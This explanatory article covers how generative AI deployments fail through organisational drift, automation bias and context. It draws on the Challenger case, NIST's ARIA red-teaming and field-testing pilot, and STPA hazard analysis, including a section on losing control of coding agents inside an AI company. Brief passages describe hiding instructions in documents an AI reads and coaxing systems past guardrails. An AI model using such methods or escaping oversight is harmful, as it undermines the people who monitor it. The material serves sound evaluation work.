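# Assessing generative AI where it is used: organisational and contextual failures

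## What it means to assess a deployment and not only a model

Companies, hospitals and public bodies use generative AI to produce text, images, sound or computer code that a person then checks, signs or acts on. Evaluators mostly test these systems in isolation, by giving them a fixed set of tasks and counting the errors. Such tests leave out everyone who handles the output afterwards, and harm can start at that stage even when the system performs exactly as it did in testing. Researchers who study this kind of harm borrow from the older fields of systems safety (the engineering of safe control in complex systems) and human factors (the study of how people work with machines).

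In an invented example, a council housing office uses an AI tool to draft replies to tenants. In 4 drafts out of every 100, the tool gets a fact wrong, such as a repair date or the amount of a debt. One officer checks 50 drafts a day against the case files and catches nine errors in ten, so about one wrong letter goes out each working week. Then a colleague leaves and the officer's load doubles to 100 drafts a day. With half the time for each draft, the officer catches only half the errors, and ten wrong letters go out each week. The extra volume alone would have doubled the number of wrong letters, and the weaker check multiplies that by five. Retesting the tool would not reveal the problem, because it still makes errors in 4 drafts out of 100.

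### Terms

The *model* is the trained AI system, which evaluators can test outside any workplace. The *deployment* is the model in use, together with its software, its users, their rules and routines, and the organisation around them. The deployment in the housing office became less safe even though the model hadn't changed.

An *organisational failure mode* is a way for harm to arise from roles, incentives, staffing, reporting lines or missing checks. The doubled caseload is one, and so is the office's failure to count the errors that slip through. A *contextual failure mode* is a way for harm to arise from using a system in a setting or for a purpose it does not suit. Suppose the office starts drafting eviction notices with the same tool. A wrong date in a letter about a dripping tap is a nuisance, but a wrong date in an eviction notice could make someone lose their home, so an error rate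 that was tolerable for the first job is too high for the second. More staff would help with the caseload, but the office would probably need to ban using the tool for eviction notices.

*Sociotechnical evaluation* assesses the people, the organisation and the technology together. It can include *field testing*, in which evaluators observe ordinary users using a system under realistic conditions. Safety engineers also have formal methods, such as STPA and FRAM, for working out in advance how a deployment could fail. In *red-teaming*, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system misbehave. They might hide instructions in a document that the system will read, or keep rephrasing a request until the system reveals something it should withhold.

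### Work as imagined and work as done

The housing office's written procedure describes *work as imagined*, in which the officer opens the case file for every draft and checks each date and figure against it. In the *work as done* by the third month, the officer reads each draft for sense, opens the file only when something looks odd, and has learned which kinds of letter the tool tends to get wrong.

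Work normally differs from the written instructions for it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) observed that workers practically never follow instructions to the letter, even in nuclear power stations. The writer of an instruction usually has a single task in mind, whereas the worker has several under way and knows about conditions that day that the writer could not foresee. Civil servants can disrupt an office without walking out by following every rule. Rasmussen noted that, as a result of this gap, accident investigators can always find somebody who broke a formal rule by doing what everyone did, and the report then blames human error.

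An assessor who finds a gap between intended and actual practice has therefore not necessarily found a danger. Whether the gap is growing, and what practice is moving towards, matters more. *Drift* is the gradual movement of practice away from what was intended, whether or not anyone has come to accept it as normal. Three researchers, each starting from accidents unrelated to AI, explained drift differently.

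### Vaughan and the Challenger O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven crew members. O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, had failed and let hot gas through. A presidential commission found that NASA managers had gone ahead with the launch despite objections from the contractor's engineers, who feared the effect of cold on the rubber. Engineers had already found erosion on the primary O-rings in 14 of the 24 earlier missions, according to *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023).

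The commission's report pointed to managers who knowingly broke rules to keep to a schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan took up the case expecting to study that rule-breaking. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's own procedures and found that all three complied. Commission members had been angry, for example, that a manager repeatedly "waived" a launch constraint on the boosters. At NASA, a launch constraint called for an extra review before flight, and a waiver was the signed document that recorded an exception after that review.

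Vaughan abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. She found that the same sequence recurred launch after launch. Engineers found O-ring damage after a mission, recorded it as a signal of possible danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk based on that analysis. The first such decision set a numerical limit. When the next mission came back safely, that limit became a precedent for flying with damage again, and over the years NASA accepted more and more erosion. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had produced the charts that supported the earlier approvals.

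She calls this the *normalisation of deviance*, the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because no harm has followed. The standard here was how engineers expected the joint to perform. They followed the official rules for accepting a risk, so a compliance audit of the boosters would have shown no violations.

The evidence also looked less alarming as it arrived than it does in a list. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes how a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which persuaded engineers that their fix had worked. Some damage came from circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Later, damage became so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Money and schedule mattered too, though mostly by affecting what people focused on. A booster manager told Vaughan that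 he had spent more time on faulty parachutes because a lost booster was expensive: "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings."

NASA had a four-tier, adversarial review meant to catch such problems. At the lowest tier, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top tier, the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the ambiguity had gone. Vaughan uses the term *structural secrecy* for the way that passing information up the organisation obscured how serious the O-ring damage was, even though nobody concealed it.

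The main objection to accounts of drift is that they are easy to write in hindsight. Anyone who reads the O-ring file today knows that it ended in disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to see "acceptable risk" on the booster charts. Vaughan's own research found the same words on charts for other shuttle components, because NASA's procedure called for them. More than 700 parts were in the same category of catastrophic failure as the boosters. Only two shuttles were ever lost, so a file full of accepted anomalies is a poor predictor of an accident.

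Vaughan's defence rests partly on her method. She relied heavily on documents written before the Challenger accident and asked what they meant to the people who wrote them. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 also supports her account. Columbia broke up after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and only months before the accident NASA had moved the problem to a less serious category. The official investigators compared their findings with Vaughan's account of Challenger and found few differences in the organisational causes. The match is striking but not independent, because Vaughan worked on the investigation's staff.

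Both cases ended in disaster, and nobody has studied in the same detail the accepted anomalies that came to nothing. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to the companies that build AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, and they concede that the full record exists only after the failure it is supposed to predict. A partial answer is to track something that people can count before a failure. Sedlar and colleagues cite an analysis of shuttle missions in which the number of reported anomalies fell before each disaster, probably because staff had stopped regarding them as anomalies. A *drift indicator* is a quantity like this, tracked over time to show whether a check is weakening. For the housing office, it could be the share of drafts that the officer approves without opening the case file.

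### Snook and practical drift

On 14 April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators spent nearly two years on the case and found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, an Army officer, attributes the accident to *practical drift*, which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He concludes that everyone had behaved much as organisational theory would predict.

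Leveson, Allen and Storey describe such uncoupling in detail in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. Fighters were supposed to sweep the no-fly zone before any allied aircraft entered it. The helicopters had an official exemption because they flew so often to a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency for flights outside the zone. The operation's commander later testified that staff had presented this to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' jam-resistant radios. The fighter pilots had orders to switch off jam resistance when talking to several other types of aircraft, but the helicopters were missing from the list. So the crews could not speak to each other, and the fighter pilots believed that no friendly helicopter was in the area.

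Each arrangement suited the unit that used it, but together they became lethal when one group's safety depended on what another group knew. Leveson and colleagues explain the accident differently, as a failure of control at several levels of command, so their facts illustrate Snook's idea but do not confirm it. Also, an exemption that officers formally grant is a change to the rule, and this one was dangerous only because the fighter pilots were not briefed on it. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* describes Snook's idea in terms of work as imagined and work as done: operators adapt general rules to local tasks, and the danger comes when nobody reports the adaptation back to the centre.

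### Rasmussen and the boundary of safe performance

Rasmussen asked why practice moves in one direction. He pictured a workplace as a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Within it, people constantly vary how they do the job, which Rasmussen compared to the jostling of molecules in a gas. Workers find ways that take less effort and managers press for ways that cost less, so practice moves away from the economic and workload boundaries and towards the safety boundary. Staff feel the workload every day and managers see the costs, but often nobody can see the safety boundary until someone has crossed it.

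Extra safeguards can hide the movement, because skipping one has no visible effect while the others still hold. How safe it is for one person to skip a safeguard then depends on what people in other departments have done with theirs. Rasmussen traced the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to separate choices about cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and berths, made by people who were each trying to save money locally and could not see the whole. The housing office could fail in the same way if the officer skims the sums in each letter because the finance team samples them every month, while the finance team cuts its sample because an officer reads every letter.

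Rasmussen concluded that a wider safety margin tends not to last, because people adapt to it, and that a safety campaign works only while someone keeps up the pressure. Many people who run safety programmes still resist this conclusion. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible to the people near it and give them practice in coping there.

Many departures from formal rules are improvements. Rasmussen thought operators' violations of such rules were quite rational, given their workload and timing. The literature that Sedlar and colleagues reviewed includes cases of clinicians skipping steps to spare a patient discomfort, and of staff using workarounds to fill gaps in the official procedure. If an assessor counted every departure as a failure, the remedy would be stricter obedience to rules that may not work.

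Assessing a deployment includes examining what happens to an adaptation once it exists. One of the reviewed papers describes how faulty barcode scanners disrupted the work of hospital staff, who skipped the scan to give patients their medicines on time. The shortcut kept the ward running and was also the best available evidence that the scanners needed repair. If nobody records such a shortcut, nobody fixes the fault, and new staff learn the shortcut as part of the job. An assessor should find out why people depart from the procedure before deciding whether to change the procedure or what people do.

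### How the three accounts differ

More than one of these accounts can fit the same deployment, but an investigator needs different evidence for each. In Vaughan's account, people notice the departure, discuss it, judge it acceptable and sign it off, so the evidence is in risk assessments and meeting papers. Practical drift can happen without such a decision, as separate groups settle into habits that suit their own work, so the investigator has to compare what each group does with what the others believe it does. Rasmussen says the least about people's beliefs and focuses on cost and workload. He would have expected the housing officer to start skimming as soon as the caseload doubled, before any letter went out unread.

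None of the accounts depends on bad faith or on AI. They do not cover the particular ways people misjudge machines, which human factors researchers have studied separately.

### People as monitors of machines

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. For example, the housing officer sends a letter with the draft's repair date of 21 March, even though the case file open in front of them gives 12 March. *Complacency* is slack monitoring of a machine that has been reliable so far, as when the officer never opens the file. Automation bias can appear on the first day of a deployment, but complacency usually develops after a run of good results, which is why it contributes so readily to drift.

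A related effect occurs when warnings are too frequent. Sedlar and colleagues cite research indicating that train drivers on some journeys pass one cautionary signal after another and have largely stopped taking them seriously. Users of an AI tool that attached a warning to every draft might do the same.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which generally means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People do this badly, because even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which little happens. Skills also fade without use, so the operator who has to take over is out of practice. Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but a reviewer of AI drafts has much the same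 job, reading long stretches of acceptable text that occasionally contain a plausible mistake.

Her argument gives reason to doubt that a better model will solve the problem. At the start, the housing tool made errors in 4 drafts out of 100 and the officer caught nine in ten of them, so 4 letters in every 1,000 went out wrong. Suppose the office buys a tool that errs in only 1 draft out of 100, but the officer, who now sees errors far less often, comes to catch only six in ten. Then 4 letters in every 1,000 still go out wrong. To learn whether the officer's attention would fall that far, the office has to measure it, for example by adding drafts with deliberate errors to the queue.

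### When to call it normalisation of deviance

Since the Challenger disaster, writers on safety have applied Vaughan's term, "normalisation of deviance", to refineries, hospitals, railways and fire services. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases and found 33 papers that used it, or the related idea of risk normalisation, for safety in high-risk industries. Fourteen concerned healthcare. Recurring factors included pressure to produce, workplace culture, poorly designed procedures and the absence of bad consequences. The reviewers linked these factors in a loop in which a shortcut saves time, nothing goes wrong, the risk seems smaller and the shortcut becomes routine. According to some of the papers, a new safeguard can also start this loop, because staff feel protected and relax the old precautions. This risk matters wherever an organisation justifies an AI tool by promising that a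 person will check its output.

Barkett and colleagues overstate the review's findings when they cite it as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector it examined. The reviewers searched for papers that already used the concept, so it was bound to appear in each industry. Most of the papers offered no new data, one person did the coding, and the reviewers call their model preliminary and untested. The review does show that people who investigate very different workplaces find the concept useful and offer similar explanations, but it cannot establish how common the process is or that less pressure to produce would stop it.

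The meaning of the term has also loosened. At NASA it referred to damage that engineers accepted by following the rules, while many later writers use it for staff who skip steps in a procedure. Both uses are workable if whoever makes the claim can produce three kinds of evidence:

- **A standard that existed beforehand.** It can be a written procedure, or an engineering expectation like the one for the O-ring joints. Without one there may well be a missing check, but there is nothing to deviate from. New technologies often lack settled standards, and whatever the industry happens to do then becomes the baseline.
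- **Repeated departures that people knew about.** One lapse is not enough. If nobody has noticed the departures, the right word is drift.
- **Acceptance, on the ground that nothing bad has happened.** A signed waiver would count, as would a lower target, a shortcut that trainers teach to new staff, or a supervisor who sees the figures every month and has stopped asking about them.

A practice can meet all three conditions without ever causing an accident, and a disaster can result from a plain mistake that doesn't meet them. Leaving the outcome out of the test is the best protection against hindsight, because an assessor can apply the test while the deployment is still running.

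Acceptance is the hardest part to judge, since organisations also change their standards for good reasons. Analysis behind a change doesn't rule out normalisation, because NASA's engineers had plenty of analysis. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether changes over time follow new information about safety or pressure from competitors. People in a single workplace can make a similar check. Suppose the housing manager drops the rule about opening every case file. If the manager first had someone recheck a few hundred sent letters against the files, and was ready to keep the rule if there were many errors, the office has revised its standard. If the manager dropped the rule because no tenant had complained, the office has normalised the departure, whether or not anyone complains later.

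## A US government pilot that tested the same applications in three ways

An office can recheck the letters it has sent only after it starts using the tool. Some evaluators try to involve people in testing earlier. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to do this in 2023. In 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, tried a similar approach, testing applications with scripted prompts, deliberate attacks and ordinary use.

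### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes evaluating each risk at three layers. *Capability* evaluation covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs and training data. *Human interaction* evaluation covers whether the system works for its users, whether it works better for some groups than others, and how it affects the people using it. *Systemic impact* evaluation covers the system's surroundings, such as an economy, public debate or a hospital. The idea comes from systems safety engineers, who concluded that checking components one at a time does not suit systems in which software and people interact freely. Evaluators can work at all three layers at once.

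Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their worked example. At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often the system states falsehoods, for instance by checking its output against Wikipedia. The error rate alone does not show how much harm those falsehoods will cause. A video of a cat scuba diving is false but unlikely to fool anyone, whereas a believable error about a medicine might fool many people.

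At the human interaction layer, evaluators run experiments to see whether people believe the output and whether it changes their opinions. They can test safeguards in the same way. Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence that labelling some content as fake can make people more likely to believe unlabelled content. Testing only the labelling software would not reveal that side effect.

At the systemic layer, researchers look for changes across a population, such as falling trust in the news or a growing share of synthetic content. One study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, in places with different levels of access to an AI system. These effects take time and wide use to appear, so evaluators can only forecast them before release, not measure them.

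The housing office would belong at the third layer, which includes small local systems such as a clinic. That layer also includes labour markets and the natural environment, which call for very different methods. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) suggest that model developers should have the main responsibility for evaluating capability, application developers for human interaction, and outside parties for systemic impact. Their scheme gives no separate role to an organisation that buys a tool, although that organisation sets the caseload and decides who checks the output.

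### What existing evaluations covered

The DeepMind team also surveyed safety evaluations, but only those that researchers had already applied to generative AI by 10 October 2023. Weidinger and Isaac report that 85.6% of these evaluations tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. The team compiled the list from evaluations that it and its reviewers knew about.

Much the same team then searched academic databases systematically. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations published up to 15 December 2023 and again found few that studied users or wider effects. The second survey supports the first, but their cut-off dates are only two months apart, too close to show a trend.

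Later work has counted different things. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of yes-or-no outcomes, and that 66% did not explicitly specify the risks they uncovered. Because it covers only benchmarks, it cannot show whether studies of users have become more common, so the 2023 shares should not be read as a description of the field today.

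In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks leave out most of what happens after a system produces its output. They distinguish *first-order effects*, the immediate outputs, from *second-order effects*, the longer-term consequences of using the system. For example, the accuracy of an AI summary is a first-order matter, but whether it helps staff do better work is a second-order one that also depends on the staff. They describe red-teaming as a way to find failures and field testing as a way to measure how far those failures occur in regular use. *Reality Check* is a position paper, but several of its authors had worked on a NIST programme that used both methods.

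### How NIST set up the pilot

The programme is called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, according to the official report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each application was a chatbot for one or more of three tasks:

- **TV Spoilers.** Discuss a television series without giving away the plot.
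- **Meal Planner.** Suggest meals that respect the user's dietary needs and preferences.
- **Pathfinder.** Help plan a trip with accurate information.

These tasks are harmless substitutes for more serious ones. In the instructions to testers that NIST (2025) published with the report, spoilers represent private, proprietary or dangerous information. Meals that ignore a dietary restriction represent the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias, and invented landmarks represent falsehoods stated with confidence. Members of the public could therefore attack the applications without putting real secrets at risk. But a person avoiding spoilers has little to lose, and may check an answer less carefully than someone reading a letter about a debt.

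NIST tested at three levels. In *model testing*, typically a single engineer ran a fixed script of prompts. The television script had three prompts, the meal script eight and the travel script five. The meal script began with a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, followed by requests for versions to suit a vegetarian, a person with nut allergies and a coeliac patient, among others.

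In red-teaming, volunteers tried to make the applications break their *guardrails*, the rules about what an application may tell the user and what it must withhold. An application could break them by revealing a spoiler or by refusing to give harmless information. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, ran a public exercise with NIST in September and October 2024, open to any US resident aged 18 or over. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled.

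In field testing, people used the applications for their own purposes within the three tasks. Before each task, they had a conversation on any topic they liked. They then chatted until they felt they had the information they needed, and filled in a questionnaire.

### From conversations to a score

Seven annotators judged a total of 508 conversations. When asked whether an application had broken a guardrail, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. Yes made up 29% of the definite answers. In a separate set of judgements that NIST calls calibrated, the share was 18%.

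*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes how NIST turned the annotations and questionnaires into scores for three of the seven applications. The scores draw on the opinions of 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers, and on annotations of 196 sessions. NIST converted each answer to a number from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. It averaged the answers to each question, then averaged the questions to get one score from the annotators and another from the testers. The mean of those two is the score for that level of testing. Model testing has only an annotators' score because it used a script instead of human testers.

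The application's overall score is the score of its riskiest level. User satisfaction therefore cannot offset a successful attack, but a small and unreliable sample at one level can determine the overall score. NIST calls this score the Contextual Robustness Index and publishes the intermediate scores in a tree diagram so that readers can trace a bad result back to the questions behind it.

### Where the three levels agreed and disagreed

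| Level | Pathfinder application | TV Spoilers application | Meal Planner application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (riskiest level) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application did worst at a different level. An evaluator with only the scripts would have worried about the meal planner and seen little wrong with the travel application, while one with only field tests would have worried most about the television application. NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task. Comparing the rows is also risky, because the levels used different people and partly different questions, and the scores come without margins of error.

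The different questions matter because some barely separate the applications. In field testing, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for superfluous information. Their tasks are unrelated, so such close scores probably reflect the question more than the applications. The whole category containing that question received only 65 annotations, from two annotators.

A fairer comparison uses only the five questions that annotators answered at all three levels. The average of NIST's published scores for those five is as follows:

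| Level | Pathfinder application | TV Spoilers application | Meal Planner application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 3.04 | 3.74 | 3.41 |
| Field testing | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

Red-teaming now shows more risk than field testing for every application. It also scores higher on guardrail violations, with 3.87 against 3.42 for travel, 5.40 against 3.26 for television and 4.24 against 2.50 for meals. This fits the roles described in *Reality Check*, where attackers show what can go wrong and ordinary users show how much of it happens in normal use. The scripted tests differ from both, with the lowest risk for two applications and about double the risk found at the other levels for the third.

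Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the meal planner's result. Users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The first reason cannot explain most of the gap, because annotators also judged the field conversations and found them much better than the scripted ones. On general functionality, where a lower score is better, they gave the meal planner 9.00 in model testing and 1.88 in field testing. The other two reasons may explain the gap, or it may be due to chance, since Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores came from small samples.

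The television application scored poorly in field testing for a different reason. Field testers rated it accurate and reported no spoilers, but it scored 5.00, the middle of the scale, on helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. An application that withholds too much would get ratings like these. A scripted test or an attacker hunting for spoilers might not reveal that kind of failure, and staff who find a tool unhelpful may start to work around it.

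The ranking of the levels for this application also depends on how NIST summarised the field testers' questions. NIST used the median (the middle value), which was 5.00. Using the mean, 3.33, would have lowered the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46 and made red-teaming, at 3.55, the riskiest level. The testers' complaints would be the same either way, so the answers to individual questions are more informative here than the totals.

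Greenberg and colleagues report some agreement. Unnatural dialogue, superfluous content and guardrail violations recurred across the applications, and both testers and annotators gave more favourable than unfavourable judgements. The researchers do not use the scores to rank the models.

The questionnaire asked field testers whether they trusted the application, whether they could rely on it, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Annotators also recorded whether the output might strike a user as confident or persuasive. These items come closest to measuring automation bias, and the index uses none of them. NIST's *AI Evaluations*, an early overview, had promised metrics of "technical and societal robustness", but the pilot scored only validity and reliability, roughly whether the application did its job consistently.

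### Members of the public using chatbots for medical decisions

The field testers in ARIA judged the answers themselves, so a tester who didn't notice that an answer was wrong could give it full marks. NIST also had no comparison group doing the same tasks without AI. A University of Oxford trial had both a set of correct answers and a comparison group.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot using GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source it liked. All three models date from 2024 and are now old.

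When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

Part of the loss came from what users left out, since they had to decide which symptoms to mention, while a model tested alone received the whole scenario. Information was also lost when a chatbot suggested a relevant condition and the user did not include it in the final answer. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, but the simulations did not predict how real people would fail.

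The size of the gap is specific to those models. A newer model that asks better questions might narrow it, but only a trial with people could show by how much. The design is still useful because the control group let the researchers see that access to a capable model had not improved people's decisions. Neither a benchmark nor a satisfaction survey would have revealed this. Studies of clinicians using AI at work raise further issues because clinicians have professional training and are accountable for their decisions.

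### Test volunteers and working staff

The people in both studies did tasks that researchers had set. They had no queue of other cases, no manager watching their output and no colleague relying on them to catch a mistake. A volunteer with unlimited time could check the housing office's drafts far more carefully than the officer can with a doubled caseload.

NIST defines *context* to include the social, cultural and organisational environment in which people use a system, but the pilot's basic unit is a session in which one tester uses one application. A session can reveal a confusing answer or a user who believes it too readily, but because it involves only one person, it cannot reveal that two departments are each relying on the other's checks. The pilot therefore misses most organisational failure modes, however many sessions NIST runs.

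The tested software may also differ from the workplace version. NIST reached the applications through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and testers worked inside NIST's own test environment. An employer's product may add a search function, a document store or a button that sends the draft. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that access to web search, among other things, changes what a model produces, and concludes that organisations relying on tests of a single form of access cannot know whether users will see the same behaviour.

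Problems that develop over time are harder to test for. A single short session comes too early to show complacency or drift. A test on the housing officer's first day, for example, would have missed the shortcuts taken in the third month. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* makes a similar point about individual users, arguing that some harms develop only through sustained interaction and that current evaluations miss them.

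Weidinger and colleagues list methods that cover longer periods, each with drawbacks. Evaluators can monitor how people use a system after release, but this rarely shows what caused a change. Researchers can spend time inside an organisation during a pilot to see how its staff really work, but the findings may not apply elsewhere, and some people are already exposed to the system by then. Short tests like ARIA's avoid some of these difficulties because evaluators can run them before a system is in use and repeat them with the same instructions on another application.

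An organisation could combine the two approaches. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. The housing office could adapt the method by using its own officers as the field testers, giving them real case files and a normal day's workload, and adding drafts with known errors to the queue. It would also need to compare them with officers who write letters without the tool. If the office repeated the exercise after one month and after six, without telling officers which drafts were tests, it could see whether they were still catching the errors.

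## A hazard analysis of coding agents inside an AI company

A trial like that needs a working tool and people to use it, but analysts can look for hazards before either is available by working from a description of who will do what. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three methods of this kind to an AI company whose engineers use *coding agents*, AI systems that write software and run commands with some independence.

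The researchers pieced together a generic company from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, from legislation and from research on controlling AI agents. They assumed it already has safeguards: staff review an agent's code before it enters the shared codebase, automated monitors check agents' activity, and at least some agents have restricted access to the company's systems. The harm in question is *loss of control*, which Carlucci and colleagues define as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes AI makes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, a company can lose control because its procedures are slow.

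### Safety as a control problem

STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, grew out of the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, who also analysed the helicopter shootdown over Iraq. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A *controller* is a person, team or program meant to keep a process within safe limits. It issues commands, called *control actions*, and receives information about the process, called *feedback*. The controller uses this feedback to form a *process model*, a picture of what the process is doing, which it uses to choose its next action.

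A normally correct action can cause an accident when a controller's picture of the process is wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed. Sensors on the legs gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew that unfolding legs produced such signals, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses a similar lander accident to show how false feedback leads to a wrong process model, which leads to an unsafe command.

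Some accidents happen without a false reading, when every device works as its designers intended. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries in Washington state and switched off their engines. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

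People are controllers too, and missing feedback can look like human error. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. The best solution was to add the missing movement rather than retrain the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

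### STPA on a tool that drafts discharge letters

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI tool to draft discharge letters. Each letter tells the patient's general practitioner (GP) what happened in hospital and which medicines the patient should now take. A doctor checks the draft and signs it. An STPA of this deployment has four steps.

Analysts first list the *losses*, the outcomes that the people involved would find unacceptable, such as injury to a patient or a breach of confidentiality. They then list the *hazards*, the states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. Two hazards here are that a signed letter lists the wrong medicines and that a letter reaches the GP too late to be useful. The hospital can't control whether a busy GP will notice a mistake, so the analysts assume that the GP won't.

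Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards, general enough to cover causes that nobody has thought of yet. "The tool invents a dose" would be a poor entry because it is one possible cause of a wrong letter, and analysts who start there may never look beyond the tool. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "a signed letter must list the medicines that the patient should now take".

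In the second step, the analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram with the people who have the most authority at the top. The ward manager sets the rules and staffing. The doctor is below the manager and can edit, reject or sign a draft, and the tool is below the doctor. Downward arrows show control actions and upward arrows show feedback. Drawing the diagram can itself expose a fault. For example, if the manager receives a weekly count of letters sent on time but no information about mistakes, they can order a second check of the letters but can't tell when one is needed.

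The official hierarchy can also be misleading. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) used STPA on three AI systems, including one that predicts sepsis in premature babies. The sepsis system officially supports the doctor's decision, but they argue that if a hospital makes its use compulsory, the system constrains what the doctor can decide and in effect becomes the controller. The same could happen with the discharge-letter tool if doctors had to justify every change to a draft.

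In the third step, the analysts examine each control action for four ways it could be unsafe. The table shows this analysis for the doctor's signature and for a second check, in which the manager has a pharmacist read every letter for a time.

| Type of unsafe control action | The doctor signs the letter | The manager runs a second check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The doctor does not sign, although the patient has gone home and the GP needs instructions. | The manager orders no check after an update changes how the tool drafts letters. |
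| Wrong | The doctor signs a draft that lists a medicine the team has stopped. | The manager gives the job to the ward's only pharmacist while patients are waiting for urgent medicines. |
| Mistimed | The doctor signs before the last blood result arrives, and the result changes the treatment. | The manager orders the check a week after the update, when faulty letters have already gone out. |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because a signature has no duration. | The manager ends the check after three days, before the pharmacist has seen the kinds of letter that the update affected. |

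The entry about the ward's only pharmacist doesn't lead to either of the listed hazards. Leveson and Thomas treat such a mismatch as a sign that the list may be incomplete, so the analysts would add a third hazard, that patients on the ward wait too long for their medicines. The entries describe the real situation and leave out what anyone believed about it. For example, "The doctor signs a draft that lists a stopped medicine" is an unsafe control action. The doctor's belief that the list was current is a reason for that action, and the analysts identify reasons in the last step.

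That step produces *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. Suppose the tool drafts a letter at eleven and copies the medicines from the patient's record. At two, a pharmacist stops one of them. At three, the doctor signs the letter, believing it is up to date because the screen does not show when the tool read the record. In another scenario, the doctor has seen hundreds of accurate drafts and now reads only the diagnosis. Analysts also look for ways a correct action could go wrong afterwards. For example, the doctor might correct the list of medicines and sign, but the mail software might then send the earlier version.

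Each scenario suggests a remedy. The tool could warn the doctor when the record has changed since the draft, and the mail software could block every version except the signed one. An investigator who looked no further than the doctor's carelessness would miss both remedies.

### Why the researchers set aside FMEA and fault trees

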